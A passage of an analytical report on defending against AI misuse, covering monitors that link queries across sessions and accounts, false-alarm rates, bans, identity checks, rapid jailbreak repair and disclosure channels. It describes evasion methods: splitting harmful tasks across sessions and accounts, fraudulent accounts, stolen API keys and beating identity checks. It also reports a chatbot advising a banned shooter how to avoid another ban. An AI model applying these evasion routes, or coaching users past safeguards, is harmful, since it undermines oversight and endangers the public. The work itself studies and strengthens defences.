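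*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how hard such requests are to recognise. The researchers built a set of biology questions that well-protected models refused and weak unprotected models got wrong. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one; random guessing scores 0.5. A standard classifier scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on divided requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

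The natural remedy is to judge users instead of individual queries. The researchers kept a list of each user's most suspicious queries and had a language model read them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two models but by only 0.03 with the smaller one, so much of the benefit depended on the monitor's ability to connect the queries. Every detector still produced more false positives when an attacker's history included many innocent queries.

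*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) found a similar improvement with a different method. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. The monitor records which of these a user has obtained across all sessions, and flags the user once the total for one attack is high enough. Across 336 test cases, the monitor found 44.6% of the attacks when it judged each session separately and 75.0% when it added up the sessions. It recognises only attacks that the experts have listed in advance. The attackers in the test used one account and did not try to evade the monitor.

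A monitor can miss attacks even when it has the full record. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) tested one monitor that judged each session alone and another that read the complete log of all sessions. Both monitors' detection rates were about half as high when attacks were spread across sessions, so that no single session looked harmful, as when they were buried in ordinary activity. The complete log fit easily within what the second monitor could read at once, so a lack of space does not explain the drop.

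If the attacker spreads the task over several accounts, the developer has to look for connections between accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this while the model is in use. An ordinary monitor first scores every request. The system then groups similar requests from all accounts, and when a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious parts together. Only a small share of requests reaches this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

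The researchers hid cyberattacks among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it, much as Greenblatt did. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly interrupted 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false positive rate caught 55%. The new monitor's advantage was larger with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one. The new monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the people testing the system tended to reuse variants of their attacks across accounts.

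That is real progress, but it is a long way from 99.4% detection with 0.1% false positives, and the researchers say the method does not solve the problem. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that when attackers could retry from accounts the service could not connect, none of the ten monitoring policies tested reliably stopped divided tasks without wrongly blocking more than 1% of comparable harmless requests. Developers therefore also need other measures, such as reliable identity links or a cost for each new account.

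Timing also matters for divided tasks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a harm window, which opens when an AI agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. A flag raised after the window closes may help the police but cannot prevent the harm. The monitor that works across accounts also caught attacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary one.

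### How many false alarms for each attacker?

In practice, far fewer than one conversation in 100 comes from an attacker, and this rarity determines how much work reviewers have. Suppose a biology service handles ten million queries a month, and ten attackers send 100 of them each, so that one query in 10,000 is harmful. At Greenblatt's rates, the monitors flag 50 of the 1,000 harmful queries and about 10,000 of the harmless ones, or 200 false alarms for each harmful query flagged. If each review takes 15 minutes, the service needs about 16 full-time reviewers.

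One confirmed query is enough for a ban, so most of the 50 real alarms are redundant. The reviewers will typically catch all ten attackers, checking about 1,000 false alarms for each one. A company could afford that much review for a specialised service.

If a share b of queries is harmful, and the monitor flags a share d of harmful queries and a share f of harmless ones, it raises (1 − b)f / (bd) false alarms for each real one. In the table, f is always 0.1%.

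| Share of queries that are harmful | False alarms per real alarm, 5% detection | False alarms per real alarm, 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,053 |

Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare enough. If a general chatbot handles a billion queries a day, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about a million false alarms. This is a good argument for Greenblatt's separate biology service, because it keeps most innocent traffic away from the strictest monitoring. For cybercrime, where the developer has to monitor its main product, Greenblatt proposed cheap monitors on every query, more expensive ones on whatever looked suspicious, and human review of perhaps 0.01% of queries. At a billion queries a day, people would still have to review 100,000.

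Results from research tests need adjusting for the ratio of harmless to harmful conversations before anyone applies them to a real service. A false positive rate of 1.47% means about 1.5 wrongly interrupted conversations for each harmful one if there are 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, but 14,700 if there are a million.

A detector with a high overall score can also perform poorly at the low false positive rates a large service needs. On single harmful requests, the probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* had a higher AUC than three language-model classifiers, but all three did better when the comparison included only false positive rates below 10%.

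False alarms affect users as well as reviewers. If they occur at random, an innocent scientist has a 9.5% chance of triggering at least one in 100 queries and a 63% chance in 1,000. In practice, most would probably affect people who study dangerous pathogens for a living. A developer that automatically banned users after one flag would soon lose many of the customers it built the service for, so human review is essential to Greenblatt's plan.

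Reviewers would have much less work if they looked at an account only after its second flag. If detections are independent, the chance of catching an attacker who makes 100 queries falls slightly, from 99.4% to 96.3%, but the share of innocent users with 100 queries who are reviewed falls from 9.5% to less than 0.5%. These figures assume that each person uses a single account. An attacker who sent every query from a different account would never get a second flag on any of them.

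## Do account bans and identity checks work?

Catching an attacker helps only if the developer can then stop them. Greenblatt's plan assumes that a banned user stays out and that the police take over the case. Banned users have come back in several cases since 2025, and in the most notorious case the developer had not called the police.

### The tools and their costs

Closing an account is the quickest response to misuse, but a user banned by mistake may lose work that depends on the account, and people who misuse a model can often open another account. Developers therefore look for links between accounts. Anthropic uses metadata and irregular activity to find related accounts, and tries to trace them to one organisation so that it can ban the whole group.

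Identity checks make a new account harder to obtain. Anthropic can now demand proof of identity from users who show signs of abuse, such as reselling Claude or connecting from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. This spares most users from handing over documents, but the check comes only after suspicious activity. Checking everyone at sign-up would avoid that delay, but it would also exclude people without the right papers and leave the developer with a large store of identity documents to protect.

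Some customers have a legitimate need for answers that the classifiers block. In 2025, Anthropic said it vetted these customers by hand, checking whether each organisation was legitimate, complied with Anthropic's policies and kept its own systems secure. A university can probably meet these conditions more easily than an independent researcher.

Investigators also need records. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days lets it study jailbreaks and respond to them, but that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Businesses often don't want a supplier to keep their confidential material, and some use zero-data-retention services, which store nothing. Thirty days is short for a weapons project. If an amateur worked for eight weeks, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, the messages from the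 first 26 days would be deleted by the end, unless the developer had kept flagged ones for longer.

Unlike a ban, referral to the police can stop someone who no longer needs the model. It is also the most intrusive measure, because the developer passes a private conversation to the state, and a mistake can send police to an innocent person's home.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, at home and then at a secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

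O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. They banned the account, but they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

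So the monitoring worked as Greenblatt's plan requires, but the response fell short. The ban achieved little because the shooter had a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the shooter's name became public. That suggests the company needed the shooter's name to find it, in which case an identity check at sign-up might have exposed the account months earlier.

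The ban may also have taught the shooter to be careful. In September 2026, *Mother Jones* published an investigation of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), the chatbot reportedly gave tips on avoiding another ban. Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, quotes ChatGPT's advice to "be clever about it".

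Nobody can know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised that the company had not alerted the police. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so reviewers can refer a user who has not discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new rules. Because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, the looser criteria will also lead to more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone.

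A shooting takes far less technical help than a biological weapon, so losing access to a chatbot is a small obstacle to someone planning a shooting. In that case, the decision whether to alert the police is more important than the ban. A ban matters more for a project that depends on months of advice from a model.

### The hacking campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

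The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into tasks that looked legitimate individually. Their sustained activity led to their detection in mid-September. By then, the group had broken into a handful of its targets and stolen data. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so the delay before detection is unknown.

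Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. Ten days is a long time for a campaign this fast. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and in another it took two to six hours to copy and sort a database. Anthropic may have closed the most active accounts early, which would have limited the damage.

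The bans cut those accounts off from Claude and may have protected some of the remaining targets, but they could not undo the successful intrusions. Anthropic found signs that the group had already handed lasting access to other teams, who could continue without Claude, so the warning helped those victims more than the bans did.

### A biology service that came back within days

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The company that makes Claude, Anthropic, investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its location and used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content of its traffic. Anthropic does not claim that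 the scientists intended harm.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told other AI companies and the authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform on ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention.

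The operator began sending biology prompts to more permissive models and added a test that failed if Claude received a prompt it would normally reject. The classifiers and bans had pushed the most sensitive requests to other models, but the chikungunya research continued, with some editorial help from Claude. This was a partial success for Anthropic, though how much it reduced the danger to the public depends on how capable the other models were.

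The case also shows why Anthropic wanted to keep data from Fable 5. The company could find and close accounts, but because of zero data retention it could see little of what the scientists were asking.

### OpenAI's bans of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The articles OpenAI identified date from July 2025 to October 2026. If the operators used ChatGPT throughout, they had access for about 15 months before the ban.

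The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so they used VPNs to hide their location. By their own account, they also impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that in Poland, a report of one such event prompted a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

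Losing ChatGPT probably did little harm to the Russians, because they used it mostly to write progress reports for their superiors. The reports hurt them more than the ban did, because OpenAI could read them and link the group to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Exposure also led Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 of the Iranian operation's articles, to take down the invented authors' pages.

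OpenAI saw signs that the Russian accounts belonged to Politology, a successor to the influence operations of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported removing an account that it linked to Politology's work in the Central African Republic. If both companies are right, Politology had access to at least two developers' models, and a ban by one did not affect its access to the other's.

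### What reports of caught misuse leave out

All these cases involve attackers who were caught. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this count doesn't show what share of such accounts it detected. Anthropic would have missed about 92 accounts if it caught 90% of them, and about 7,500 if it caught 10%. A higher count next year could result from more misuse or better detection.

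Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals they can't all see. They catch and mark one sample, then catch another, and estimate the total from how many marked animals are in the second sample. If two independent methods find n₁ and n₂ accounts, and m accounts are on both lists, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m.

Anthropic found its 832 accounts through automated safeguards and human investigations. Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards found 500 and the investigators 400, with 68 on both lists. The estimated total would be about 2,900 accounts, and Anthropic would have caught 28% of them. But investigators often start from an automated flag, as they did in the chikungunya case, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The estimate would also leave out accounts that neither method could detect.

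A more direct approach is to have testers pose as attackers and count how many the developer catches. In 2025, Anthropic planned to do this by running its monitors on participants in its jailbreak bounty programme. This would give a real detection rate, but only for people who behave like those participants.

Published cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones for its September 2026 report, and it notes that biologists who openly state a harmful aim tend to be less sophisticated. Such reports therefore overrepresent dramatic cases, and probably careless attackers too.

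But reports can make bans look less effective than they are, because an attacker who returns after a ban may appear in the next report, while one who gives up won't. The developer sees only its own traffic, so it usually can't tell whether someone who disappeared has stopped or moved to another company's model.

Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse cases in the September report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's best-protected models. Strong safeguards may have kept attackers away. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 came out only in June, so attackers had much less time to misuse it. They may also have misused it without being detected.

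Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because the developer holds the records. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the journalist who had revealed the shooter's conversations was still seeking answers from the company. In October, OpenAI challenged an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, the Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company has since lost a bid to keep the conversations private, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

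### Replacing a closed account

How much a ban hinders an attacker depends on how hard it is to replace the account. On Greenblatt's figures, an account lasts for about 19 answers on average before the monitors catch it. Someone who needed the 850 prompts that novices typically sent in Hong and colleagues' trial would therefore go through about 45 accounts. Opening that many is a nuisance if each requires a new email address, but close to impossible for an amateur if each requires a different person's passport.

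Organisations with money can get accounts in bulk. The clearest evidence comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Alibaba did this to Claude through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set.

Spreading work over many accounts also makes each account look ordinary. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 per account. Distillation takes far more queries than developing a weapon does, so an attacker with even a small share of these accounts could get by with only a few requests from each.

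Other attackers take over existing accounts. A business's software connects to Anthropic with an API key, a secret code that works much like a password. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist switched between keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. An identity check doesn't help here, because the key's owner has already passed it. Disabling the key also interrupts the owner's business.

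Attackers can also buy access from resellers, who use both fake accounts and stolen keys. Buying from them can be risky. One group claimed to sell cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

A banned user can also go to another developer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban and used it to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. Bans would deter such users more if developers told each other who they had banned. Anthropic passes findings to other developers, but the chikungunya platform could still fall back on a permissive model.

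None of these cases shows how a lone amateur reacts to a ban. Most involved states, companies or practised criminals, who are best able to replace an account. Bans may work much better against someone with one phone number and no criminal contacts, but the Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second account, which is a reason not to rely on that.

### Identity checks and vetted access in 2026

Developers don't seem to have published how many users fail an identity check or how many return after failing one. Evidence of the checks' effects is therefore indirect, and the best of it concerns restricted models.

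Since February 2026, Anthropic has detected further distillation campaigns by seven Chinese developers, all targeting models on general sale. Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which only approved customers can use. Vetting is a plausible reason, since a reseller can't obtain thousands of accounts for a product that requires an application. But the other models were also much easier to access, so the campaigns don't show how well vetting would work if attackers had no good alternative.

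A Russian-speaking criminal hacker stole an AI vendor's API keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The hacker's stated goal was to access a restricted Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The hacker tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed.

In 2025, Anthropic judged it unlikely that an attacker would exploit a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers. It relied on monitoring these customers, setting security requirements and watching for leaked keys. By September 2026, it was reporting that several groups had tried to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. As developers restrict more of their strongest capabilities to vetted customers, those customers become more attractive targets, and the weakest security among them limits how much vetting can protect.

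Identity checks are also open to fraud. The same Russian-speaking hacker used automation to pass identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces, and stockpiled the verified accounts. In a separate scheme, the hacker lured people to fake verification pages and took over their sessions after they had proved who they were. In such a case, the check confirms that a real person exists, but not that this person is using the account.

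Even when a user passes an identity check honestly, the check doesn't show what they intend to do. In two cases involving toxins, Anthropic's classifiers let most of the work through by design, because the same research could lead to a medicine or a weapon. The company concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

Such programmes will have to examine institutions as well as people. The chikungunya application listed civilian researchers, but the work was to be done at a military institute, so a check on the researchers alone could have missed the main cause for concern. Scientists also may not know the purpose of their own research. The Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. An amateur will struggle to find a real laboratory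 willing to vouch for them, a problem that a government can avoid by using one of its own.

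## Can developers fix jailbreaks fast enough?

A ban stops one user, but the jailbreak still works for everyone else who knows it. Rapid response means blocking the jailbreak itself, and it works only if the developer blocks each new one before anyone can do much harm with it.

### How a repair works

The developer first has to learn of the jailbreak from its own testers, its monitoring, an outside report or a social media post. Staff then confirm that the technique works and that the answers are dangerous, because a screenshot doesn't prove either.

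An attacker could get around a block on a jailbreak's exact text by changing a few words, so the developer has a language model write many variants of the jailbreak. The developer then retrains a classifier on these variants and on harmless requests, or adjusts the classifier's threshold. It tests the result for wrongful refusals before deploying it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which staff reproduce a reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also retried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that the new model resisted them.

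Some fixes can go out faster than others. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system that quickly releases signatures, which are fixed patterns that match a known attack. Retrained detectors follow later because they need more testing. Security companies have broken their customers' systems by releasing updates that flagged harmless activity on a huge scale, so the system releases each new version alongside the old one.

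Retraining can't fix every jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around a classifier can act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

### The first systematic test

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defence can learn from a few examples. Its benchmark, RapidResponseBench, contains six kinds of jailbreak. The defence updates itself using one or more successful examples of each kind. It is then tested on new attacks of the same kinds and on altered versions, which simulate an attacker changing a method to get past the update.

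For each kind of jailbreak, a language model wrote 1,000 variants of the observed examples. The researchers compared five ways to use them:

- retraining the classifier that reads users' requests
- writing rules that match patterns in the text
- training a simple classifier on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the requests
- showing the existing classifier the five known attacks most similar to each new request
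- adding a protective passage to the end of every request

Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each kind of jailbreak, it cut attack success by 99.6% for the original kinds and by 93.6% for the altered versions, averaged over three models. The pattern rules also did well against the original kinds but much worse against the altered versions, as expected of a method that depends on wording. Most of the benefit came from the variants. Without them, the retrained classifier let through about 12% of all attacks, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

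Wrongful refusals rose only slightly. The increase may be larger on other requests, because the researchers trained the classifier on harmless requests from the same collection they used to test it. They acknowledge that this probably improved the result.

The 93.6% reduction is more relevant to a determined attacker, but it comes from a fixed test in which nobody searched for weaknesses in the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues say that attackers who know how a developer updates its defences might design attacks around that process. Even the measured reduction leaves about a sixteenth of the original success rate, so a patient attacker could make up for the reduction with roughly 16 times as many attempts.

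Peng and colleagues also set conditions for relying on rapid response in practice. The developer has to find a jailbreak before malicious users exploit it, and fix it quickly. Each failure has to be fairly low-stakes, because a later fix doesn't help if a single answer can cause a catastrophe. The researchers think a developer is more likely to find jailbreaks in time if most people who discover them are well-meaning and use the same methods as malicious users.

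### Detectors that keep learning

A classifier also gets worse if nobody updates it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's prompts missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The researchers then had the detector retrain itself every week by labelling that week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless and training on its own labels. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as having people label every prompt. Self-training worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the old detector to recognise most of the new ones. It worked much less well from a poor start. A detector that began with one week of human labels and retrained itself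 monthly did almost no better than one that never retrained.

The self-trained detector also failed against unfamiliar attacks, catching only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers in two kinds of automated attack absent from the data. The researchers then built a second tool that tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a model gives a harmful answer, the tool separates the suspected jailbreak from the question, attaches it to ten other harmful questions, and checks whether the model answers those too. This tool caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. Because it needs a harmful answer first, it can speed up the discovery of jailbreaks but can't prevent the first successful attack.

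Jailbreaks changed slowly in the data, but they may change faster when attackers are determined. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from just 76 techniques, which the researchers sampled from a public website according to users' votes. They counted each technique as new on the day its votes peaked, so the data leave out any earlier private use. They also assumed that attackers did not try to evade the detector.

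*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Once staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, the system produces about 4,000 training examples, checks them and retrains a small classifier. The process takes about 16 hours: two of human work, five to write the examples, three to check them and six to train the classifier. Some repairs need eight more hours of training, which brings the total to 24. Doing the same work by hand takes 40 to 90 hours.

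The old classifier's mistakes show why the test for wrongful refusals matters. When users began framing requests as role-play, the classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After the update, it caught almost 98% of the harmful requests and blocked less than 2% of the harmless ones.

The number of threats developers can handle matters as well as how fast they fix each one. Over about two months, Sangfor had to deal with 15 new threats, and the system handled all but one, an attack in a language with little training data. The staff had previously managed three or four threats a month. At that rate, they would have finished at most eight of the 15, and the rest would have had to wait even if each repair was quick once it started. But Sangfor's times are weak evidence about how quickly developers could fix a long, multi-turn attack on a model's biological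 safeguards, because its threats included gambling advice and misinformation, and the system handles only single requests or single exchanges.

### The period of exposure

An attacker with a new jailbreak can use it until the developer finds and fixes it, so the period of exposure is the time taken to find it plus the time taken to fix it.

Suppose an undiscovered jailbreak has the same chance of being discovered each day, discovery takes m days on average, and developers then take R days to fix it. An attacker who needs T days of access gets them all with probability e^(−(T − R)/m) if T is greater than R, and with certainty otherwise. The table compares an attacker who collects every answer in a day with one who needs guidance for eight weeks, the length of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

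| Average time to discovery | Time to repair | Chance of one full day of access | Chance of eight full weeks of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 100% | 0.04% |
| 7 days | 14 days | 100% | 0.2% |
| 30 days | 1 day | 100% | 16% |
| 30 days | 14 days | 100% | 25% |
| 180 days | 1 day | 100% | 74% |
| 180 days | 14 days | 100% | 79% |

Rapid response can work very well against the eight-week attacker, but mainly when developers discover jailbreaks early. If discovery takes 180 days on average, cutting the repair time from two weeks to a day lowers the attacker's chance of success only from 79% to 74%. Cutting the average discovery time to 30 days, with repairs still taking two weeks, lowers it to 25%.

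An attacker who needs only one day succeeds in every row of the table, because blocking further answers doesn't take back those the model has already given. Anthropic left this single-session attacker out of its main biological threat model. Greenblatt's amateurs would need repeated sessions, though AI agents may let more attackers finish in a day.

Discovering a jailbreak late still has some value. If the developer has kept its records, it can look for earlier uses of the jailbreak, ban the accounts and alert the police. If an attacker used the model to find a software flaw, the developer can also warn the software company, which may be able to fix it before an attack, but there is no equivalent fix if the attacker obtained a weapon design.

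A repair also doesn't stop an attacker who can find another jailbreak. If each jailbreak lasts L days and the next one takes h days to find, the attacker has access L/(L + h) of the time. That is 91% if each jailbreak lasts ten days and the next takes one day to find, but 9% if those numbers are swapped. Fast repairs therefore help most when jailbreaks are hard to find. AISI needed just over seven hours to break a well-defended model in 2025, so an equally skilled attacker could replace a blocked jailbreak within a day or so. Testers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, and finding a replacement against a system like that might take months.

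Fixing a jailbreak faster reduces harms that add up with each request. For example, if criminals use a jailbreak for fraud at a steady rate, fixing it in three days instead of 30 prevents 90% of the damage.

### Public and private jailbreaks

Developers usually fix public jailbreaks sooner than unpublished ones because they can read the posts and papers that describe them. Sangfor's staff collect new techniques from customers, their own tests, security forums and recent research. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) automates part of this work with a defence that periodically searches for new jailbreak research and popular collections of attack prompts. These methods don't help against a technique that nobody has published or reported.

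A private jailbreak shows up only in the attacker's traffic. Piet and colleagues expect that if their second tool misses the first use of a jailbreak, it will still catch the jailbreak soon after, because an effective technique spreads and the tool gets more chances to detect it. The tool gets very few chances if the attacker keeps the technique secret and asks ten questions.

However, a public jailbreak does more damage per day while it works, because anyone can copy it. Reporting a jailbreak privately lets the developer start fixing it without giving the method to other attackers.

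### Bounties and reporting channels

Bounty programmes pay people to report jailbreaks instead of using, selling or posting them. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. An ongoing programme suits rapid response better than a short contest because someone may find a jailbreak at any time. OpenAI excludes trivial cases, such as making a model use rude language, from its general safety bounty to keep the number of reports manageable.

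Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many researchers still have nowhere to send a serious finding. They say OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before they can report one involving biological or chemical weapons. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, and as far as he could tell, nobody started working on a fix.

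Fear of lawsuits may contribute to this silence. Legal scholars cited in the article have suggested that a developer might avoid recording its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence.

Anthropic's programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks that enable hacking is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the finding at a time coordinated with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. But the programme doesn't pay for reports or cover biology. Anthropic also said in June 2026 that it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Without such a team, a report that arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday could go unread until 9 a.m. on Monday. That 63-hour delay is more than twice as long as Sangfor's slowest automated repair. For the most serious jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are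 using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic plans to begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

One jailbreak can work on several companies' products. CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988, published a notice about a jailbreak that affected eight vendors' products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An attacker can keep using such a jailbreak until the last product is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current non-disclosure agreements don't clearly allow a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company to warn the others. They propose an independent clearing house that would notify every affected developer at once and publish how long each took to fix the problem.

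### Published repair times

Developers don't seem to publish such times routinely, so the available figures come from individual cases that began in different ways.

| Problem | Start of the count | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI, 2025) | Outside report | Within one business day |
| New threats to Sangfor's classifier (Ming and colleagues, 2026) | Staff confirm the threat | 16 to 24 hours |
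| Missing refusals in an early GPT-6.2 Astra (SecureBio, 2026) | Outside report | About a week |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combined ordinary software flaws with an attack on the AI to take over the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time. Engineers can often fix a software flaw directly, so the one-day repair is weak evidence of how long it takes to fix a jailbreak. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report on Fable 5 took up to two and a half weeks.

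These times all exclude the period before anyone noticed the problem, which matters more than the time taken to fix it when calculating exposure. They also come from cases that companies or their partners chose to publish, and a developer has little reason to publicise a jailbreak that kept working for months.

Hardening a whole system takes longer than fixing one jailbreak. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the two teams met roughly once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to retrain classifiers, change the product's software, or change how it enforced its rules. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they found one.

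Outsiders can't always check whether a repair worked. After AISI found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests on GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AISI could not verify the final version.

A quick fix may also block harmless users and need a second fix to correct that. In August 2026, two months after Fable 5 first came out, Anthropic updated its biology safeguards so that about 85% fewer biology-related requests went to a weaker model.

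### The comparison with software patching

Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately and gives the company time to release a patch before publishing. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes on such reports, allows 120 days. *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 of the initiative's cases and found that the median time from report to patch was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, so companies apparently use most of the time they get. A 120-day deadline would be far too long for a dangerous jailbreak, because that is more than twice the length of the eight-week project in the table.

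Developers of hosted models have some advantages over software companies. They can protect every user at once by updating a classifier on their own servers, whereas a software patch protects only those who install it. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what it fixes, then attack people who haven't installed it. They can probe a hosted classifier, but they can't download it.

A software flaw is often a specific mistake in the code, and correcting it ends that attack, but a jailbreak usually has no such mistake behind it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a model learns the boundary between acceptable and forbidden requests from examples. More examples make the boundary more accurate, but never perfect. Retraining on one jailbreak corrects the boundary around that technique but may leave similar errors elsewhere.

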